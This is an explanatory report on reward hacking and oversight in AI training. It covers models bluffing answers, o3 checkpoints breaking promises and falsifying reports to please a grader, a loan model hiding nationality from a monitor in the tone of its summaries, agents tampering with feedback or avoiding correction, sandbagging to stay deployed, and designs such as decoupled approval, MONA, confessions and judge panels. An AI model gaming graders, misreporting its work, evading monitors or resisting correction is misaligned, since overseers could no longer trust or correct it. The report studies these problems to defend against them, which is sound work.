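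For the harder puzzles, the model first trained for 200 steps with rewards only for answers that came with valid evidence, and its success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Training then switched to rewards for which the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and finished at 78–82%. The original model, trained with these rewards from the start, fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

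On the easier puzzles, a single run that started at a ratio of 3 and then dropped to 0.95 stayed 89–99% honest after the cut. When the researchers used the lottery during the generous phase, the model's success rate did not rise. Honesty fell to 29% after the same cut, then ended at 83%. The ratio for the current model was 0.93 when honesty began to recover, so the rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary.

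The schedule works best where generous rewards do little harm to the other answers, as on the puzzles. In the code task, a phase of generous rewards at a ratio of 3 would teach the model to report bugs that aren't there.

### What the model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable may no longer be able to tell which ones are. To test this, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They fitted it before training began, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles.

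Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. The models had stopped reporting the difference but still represented it. However, the probe's original cutoff would have classed 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, because training had shifted their scores towards "derivable".

This is evidence against incompetence as the explanation, at least on these puzzles. It doesn't show that the models intended to mislead anyone, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

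The models in the study had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 200 steps, with one run per code setting. The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. The standard version divides each group's rewards by their spread. The researchers calculate that this would lower the threshold on the easier puzzles from a ratio of 1 to 0.77, but they did not test it. An agent's unverified "done" resembles an unproved "correct", so the same arithmetic may contribute to false completion reports, though nobody has measured *p*, *r* and *b* for such reports.

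### When the guess about the judge becomes the target

*Reward-seeking* means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the judge rewards, whereas the bluffing models did not need to know that a checker existed. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

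Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a model can hack from a narrow habit, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, without thinking about rewards. A reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as it believes that the judge rewards good behaviour, and its answers then look exactly like those of a model that wants to do what its developers intend.

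An AI might also care about something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward in the current episode from one that wants each of its actions reinforced, and from one that wants to be deployed whatever the reward. These AIs can behave the same way while a grader is present and differently once the grader is gone.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal reward-seeking. On tests designed to detect it, two o3 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is not a reliable test either. When researchers did this with preferences that conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. A reward-seeking model that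 suspected a test would also do this, so the result does not show whether GPT-5.5 seeks reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on a way around this problem, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They change the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, a technique called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. Their contrastive version compares two copies of the same model with opposite beliefs:

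1. The researchers choose a pair of harmless alternatives in programming style, such as building a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". They describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops.
2. A language model turns each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want but never how an AI responds, because the model could simply imitate that.
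3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.
5. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of using comprehensions from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that they don't undercount changes near 0% or 100%.

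The opposing authority is meant to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may assume that users like them too, and write them for that reason. In early trials with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted them.

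To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three longer evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

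### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to whatever the documents describe. Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader. The researchers investigated this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the rise.

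A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. An agent needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and its supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if it promised never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

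| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when led to believe the grader rewards completion | Broke it when led to believe the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference in both cases. The documents always gave the leadership the opposite preference, so a model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

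The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% figure does not show that the documents taught it to break them. The belief that changed its behaviour was the one about a grader that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs, 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late, is therefore more informative than any single rate. The difference between the beliefs also grew over training in a second test, where the agent could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

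Training that rewards cheating seems to make models more responsive to a grader's preferences. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks graded by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after. The documents did not mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why these models became more responsive to the grader's coding-style preference.

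The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might recognise the documents as fiction.

Agents have also shown interest in the judge outside such experiments. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their test's scorer worked.

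Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. If developers penalise a model for breaking a promise, it may come to value keeping promises, or it may only learn that this grader checks them. Both lessons earn the same reward as long as the grader checks. Even a separate reward for honest reports could teach a model to be honest only where it expects someone to grade the report.

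## Training designs that keep an action from affecting its own verdict

Training reinforces a misleading action when that action earns a better verdict than honest work would. Developers can try to prevent this by *decoupling*, which means arranging the feedback so that an action cannot affect the verdict used to reinforce it. The simplest way is to ignore the model's verdict on itself and base the reward on ground truth, as Africa and Ting did in their Honest condition. Other designs can work where no ground truth exists, but each assumes something about the judge or the agent that may be false.

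### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent that can interfere with every channel its supervisor might use to send feedback. The supervisor gives *approval*, a score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest score now. Each training step in *decoupled approval* works as follows:

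1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second.
3. The supervisor scores the second action. The first action may corrupt this score before it reaches the agent.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the score. The action that the agent carried out gets no feedback of its own.

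If the agent tampers with the score, the extra points go to whichever action it happened to ask about. A supervisor could get much the same protection by scoring every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would then have to wait for each score.

The protection is exact if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Let π(k) be the probability that the agent asks about action k, δ(k) the supervisor's true score for k, and c the amount that tampering adds. This amount depends on the action the agent carried out, but not on the question. Training changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

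(δ(k) + c) ∇ln π(k)

where ∇ln π(k) is the direction of change in the weights that makes action k more likely. Averaged over many steps, the part that comes from tampering is the average of c ∇ln π(k). Because the agent draws the two actions independently, this equals the average of c times the average of ∇ln π(k), and the second of these is zero:

Σ π(k) ∇ln π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇(Σ π(k)) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The only remaining term is the average of δ(k) ∇ln π(k), which is the update that untampered scores would have produced. In ordinary training the agent gets feedback on the action it took, so c is large exactly when that action is tampering, and the product does not cancel.

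Suppose a cleaning robot can either clean, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score that arrives. The robot currently does each half the time, and a single weight controls how likely it is to press. At this point, each point of score for pressing raises the weight by 0.5 and each point for cleaning lowers it by 0.5. Decoupled training produces four equally likely cases:

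| Action taken | Action asked about | Score received | Change in the weight for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clean | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Clean | 11 | −5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | +5 |

The average change is −0.25, so the robot learns to stop pressing. In ordinary training, only the first and last cases occur, each half the time, so the average change is +2.25 and the robot learns to press. Decoupled training is noisier than training on accurate scores because its small average comes from two large changes that nearly cancel, but that average still has the right sign.

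The supervisor in this example only has to give pressing the button a lower score than cleaning. It will do so if pressing looks like a waste of time, even if it does not know that the button exists.

### Testing decoupled approval in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the score, so an agent can change its score by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

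| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

With decoupled approval, the agent disturbed the blocks as often as an agent that gained nothing by doing so (last row). The penalty for tampering failed even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

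Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. The first and fourth rows also use different learning algorithms. Among agents that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, switching from ordinary rewards to approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling cut it to 12%. An agent trained on ordinary approval had no reason to look for the blocks, but it threw them when it came across them on its way to the apples.

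The experiment made the supervisor's job easy because approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing what they lead to. People can judge a broad action like "clean the kitchen" more easily than a small movement of one wheel, but a broad action gives the agent more room to tamper along the way. According to *REALab* (2020), tampering is also less likely in REALab than in a real workplace, because the blocks play a smaller part in the task than people do in real tasks.

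The guarantee also fails if the corruption depends on the question. Suppose the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing. The third case in the robot example then gives a score of 1 instead of 11, and the average change becomes +1, so decoupled training also teaches the robot to press. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this pressing "self-aggrandizing". They suspect the method still works if the agent rarely takes such actions, and in this example it does. A robot that presses with probability *p* gets an average score of 10*p* for questions about pressing and 1 for questions about cleaning, so it learns to stop pressing if *p* is below 10%.

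Language models can corrupt a score in this way without any button to press. If the answer under evaluation contains praise for itself, the judge reads that praise only when scoring that answer, so drawing a separate answer to carry out doesn't remove it. Decoupled approval keeps the agent's executed actions from affecting the judge, but the text the agent submits for evaluation can still influence it, and the agent can still search for answers that the judge overrates.

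### Judging future plans by the current reward rule

Decoupled approval changes which action the feedback reinforces. Another approach changes which reward rule a planning agent uses. An ordinary agent making a plan at time *k* looks for the highest total of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over future times *t*, where S_t is the state of the world at time *t* and Θ_t is the reward rule in force then. If the agent can change Θ_t, it can raise the total by choosing a more generous rule. *Current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, replaces this with

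R(S_t; Θ_k)

so that the agent evaluates every future state by the rule in force when it makes the plan. It cannot change that rule, because the rule was already in place before it acted.

In the rocks-and-diamonds game, suppose the agent can bring two rocks and one diamond to the goal area, and the current rule mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. An ordinary agent gets 2 by delivering the rocks, but it gets 3 if it first rewrites the rule to give +1 for everything and then delivers all three objects. An agent that judges its plans by the current rule values delivering the rocks at 2 and values rewriting the rule and delivering everything at 2 − 1 = 1, so it has no reason to rewrite the rule.

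But the agent may have a reason to stop anyone else from correcting the rule. In one version of the game, if the agent walks past a user, the user sets the rule to reward diamonds. An agent that anticipates the effect of this correction expects to deliver the diamond afterwards, which the current rule values at −1. It does better under that rule by avoiding the user and delivering the rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent could have to influence its future rule is to preserve the current one, which in this case is mistaken.

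They also describe an agent that ignores how corrections will affect its later behaviour. It plans as if it will always follow the current rule, so it expects no disadvantage from walking past the user. In their example, it takes that route, receives the correction and delivers the diamond as intended. It neither resists correction nor has a reason to seek it. A designer may prefer an agent that accounts for the effect of corrections if accidental damage to the rule is the greater danger, and one that ignores it if the rule is likely to need fixing. The designer may make this choice unknowingly by picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore the effect, while some versions of a related method, SARSA, produce agents that account for it.

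These results assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on later versions of the rule. If other people can read the rule, the agent may have an incentive to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that anticipates corrections also assumes that the rule carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent may alter the rule just to learn from the user's reaction.

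Input tampering remains possible because the current rule also counts fake diamonds as real. Hibbard's remedy is to base reward on the agent's beliefs, but this depends on reading those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that stores its confidence in two possibilities as a pair of numbers. After an update to the agent's world model, the pair (0.9, 0.1) could change from meaning 90% confidence in the first possibility to meaning 90% confidence in the second. A reward rule that still used the old reading would then encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour.

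Another of their designs makes the agent predict which rule the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent then pursues that rule. Manipulating the real user gains the agent nothing, because the prediction is about a user it did not manipulate. But the agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined situation.

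All of this analysis concerns idealised planners. Everitt and colleagues say that turning it into practical training algorithms is an important next step. A language model has no explicit rule for scoring its plans, so a developer could not simply swap one rule for another.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

One design, which researchers have tried on language models, limits how far back training passes a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an early step that weakens a later check gets credit for the high score it makes possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see how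 each step helps.

Under ordinary training, action *i* in a task with *T* steps is worth

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

and under MONA it is worth r_i + A_i, where r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by making the overseer think that the action will turn out well.

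In one MONA experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not count the program's later score toward the reward for writing the tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

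In the camera game, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. If this takes 15 extra moves, the second box adds 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 to the total, and ordinary training credits that gain to the moves that blocked the camera. Under MONA, each of those moves earns only −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it.

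Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data the original researchers released. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of games.

That MONA agent had an ideal overseer, whose approval came from exact calculations. Heath replaced the overseer with classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended and hacking behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely manages to do anything has few chances to hack.

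### When approval depends on results

MONA needs approval that does not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

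With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed the applicant's low disposable income. The monitor almost never objected, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

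The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model make each loan decision from the summary, and based the summary's approval on whether the decision was right. The frozen copy gained nothing from cooperating, but the model in training again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to it. An overseer could cause the same problem without a simulation by asking a prediction market how well a summary would do. Traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score, which would raise the summary's approval.

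This requirement limits what the agent can achieve. An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see, whether it is a hack or a discovery. Farquhar and colleagues say such an agent would probably miss "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. If the overseer were perfect, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the camera game with noisy approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon also made hacking more likely.

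MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could read the expected answers in its tests and write a program that just returned them. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and fix hacking.

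### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also leave the reward for the task as it is and add a separate reward for admitting what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this approach, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

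A model that cheats on a task and admits it can therefore keep the reward for the cheating and earn another for the admission. If admitting it took away the first reward, training would teach the model to deny cheating. The reward for the confession also has to be kept from counting toward the answer, because otherwise the model could gain by breaking a rule in a way that was easy to confess.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

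### Who judges the confession

The reward model that scores the confession has no ground truth about what happened, so a model could learn to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, but argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. The reward model might also accept a false denial 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and if the reward model accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more than denying. This is the same comparison that sets the bluffing threshold.

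OpenAI tested this argument by having a weak judge grade both the answer and the confession. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting where the answers broke instructions, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures.

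This is good evidence that a judge can grade a confession even when it is too weak to grade the task. But a miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone points it out. The argument is weaker when the judge cannot check a denial. If an agent skipped ten files and the judge does not see its log, the judge might accept 95% of denials and 90% of admissions, and training would favour denial.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, it seldom confessed to anything even before training, so the improvement did not come from confessing to everything. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In most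 of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

A confession covers only a fixed set of questions, so it can miss misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask about. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though some of these tests concerned subtle influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing. A confession also doesn't prevent the misbehaviour it reports, because it comes afterward.

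Other work in 2026 varied how closely the report is tied to the answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested prompting a model to write a report together with its answer, without training it for honesty. As the title indicates, the report mirrored the answer. Such a report will tend to omit whatever the answer omits, so asking for a separate section is not enough to get an independent verdict.

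OpenAI's confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could alter the model's ordinary work even though the rewards for answers and confessions are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers switch off while the model does its main task. Developers can then train the reporter to be as suspicious as they like without affecting the main task.

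### Verdicts that matter for other reasons

All these designs control how a verdict affects reward, but a verdict can have other effects. For instance, a confession may persuade a developer to withdraw the model. Because of such effects, Africa and Ting warn, though they have not tested it, that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that never affect its reward, perhaps to influence which data is used in future training.

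The proofs for decoupled approval and MONA do not rule this out, because they concern only what the training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, a model with a "character" of its own might still pursue hacks for other reasons. Other parts of its training could, for instance, give it a wish to be deployed.

Confessions are especially exposed to this problem because OpenAI wants to use them to monitor models in deployment. If developers act on confessions, a model whose goal is to stay deployed has an incentive to hide whatever would get it withdrawn. Developers could remove that incentive by promising never to act on a confession, but then confessions would be of little use.

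The sandbagging test offers some evidence that models can act on the later effects of a verdict. Under its stated conditions, a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, and in some runs the model deliberately gave wrong answers to stay below that score. Because the test spelled out the consequence, it doesn't show that a model would work one out for itself. A more direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward for honest confessions, but lead only one to believe that confessing prevents deployment. If that copy confessed less often to the same misbehaviour, the separate reward would not have been enough to keep it honest.

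## Checking work with a different judge or with evidence

People who use a finished model can't change its training, but they can choose who or what checks its work. The simplest check is to ask the same model to look again. Asking one or more different models makes the check more independent. Some checks rely on evidence that the actor did not write, such as a test result, instead of opinion.

### A fresh copy of the same model

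A fresh copy has the same weights as the actor but sees only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write bug fixes and then rate them. When a model rated a fix in a new conversation, as text supplied by the user, a working fix outscored a faulty one 99% of the time. When it rated the fix in the same reply that produced it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because faulty fixes got higher ratings. In a test with malicious instructions planted in the code, the same bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed those instructions.

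The bias is strongest when a model rates something it has just done, so developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources can miss it. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

A fresh session is cheap, but it doesn't catch many more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The study scored each review by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the review reports):

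F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the 1.5-point difference between that and the fresh-session score could be due to chance.

The fresh copy also keeps every false belief stored in the weights, so it will tend to approve the mistakes that those beliefs caused.

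### A judge from another family

A model from another developer may not make the same mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 items, which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so those results are hard to verify.

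Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

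Kim and colleagues tested judges that graded answers by comparing them with their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer wrong when their own answer was wrong. A judge from another company may also favour the actor if the actor trained on that judge's outputs, an effect called preference leakage.

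### Panels and shared errors

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask three and take the majority. Suppose each errs 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

The panel then makes about half as many errors as a single judge. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge, so the money spent on the other two is wasted.

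Real panels fall in between. A common measure is the correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For a panel of *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number says how precisely the panel measures an average error rate. It does not predict how often the majority will be right.

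In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and five judges gave 90% as many effective votes as nine. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though identifying the best member requires some ground truth.

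When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

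*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges, each with an 8% error rate, would have been right about 98% of the time.

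Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, because they tend to fail on different items. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Adding judges with independent errors therefore helps only if those judges are accurate enough.

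Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system was significantly better under a test that treated every vote as separate evidence, but not under a test that allowed for shared errors.

Panels do help against a bias that only one member has. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on programming tests with the majority vote of five model families, the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from about 20 to 4. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to pass the same failed tests. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to move each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but they acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges would remain or even grow.

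Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper "decision models" and reports that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Cascades, in which a cheap judge passes some cases to an expensive one, therefore gained little.

### Hiding the author

*Blinding*, which means not telling the judge who produced the work, is easy to add to any of these arrangements. It removes the effect of labels. In the labelling experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten judges scored work higher when told it was their own.

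A blinded review has to present the work as new material from the user, because removing a name is not always enough. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect on its judgement, while placing the text in the model's own turn of the conversation had a large one. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the real names than when they saw aliases, while small models favoured theirs more.

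A blinded judge may also recognise the text itself. A third model could paraphrase everything first, but it might introduce or fix errors, and paraphrasing wouldn't remove a false belief that the actor and judge share. Another easy remedy is to have the judge compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of overall. In tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

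### Comparing a report with the record

All these judges give opinions about a piece of text. When the text is an agent's report of its own work, a checker can compare it with the log of commands and results. Some comparisons need no model, such as OverclaimBench's count of the files an agent opened.

Most claims need interpretation. Yang, He and colleagues built *FaithDetector* to check reports from real coding sessions. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the log up to that point, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and a reason. It checks for the kinds of error the researchers had already catalogued, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. Its input excludes anything that happened after the report, including the user's complaints.

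FaithDetector itself runs on a language model, GPT-6 Astra. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims that people had labelled, using *macro-F1*, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Most claims are faithful, so a detector that never flagged a claim would be right most of the time, but its F1 on unfaithful claims would be zero.

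| | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims | F1, unfaithful | F1, faithful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

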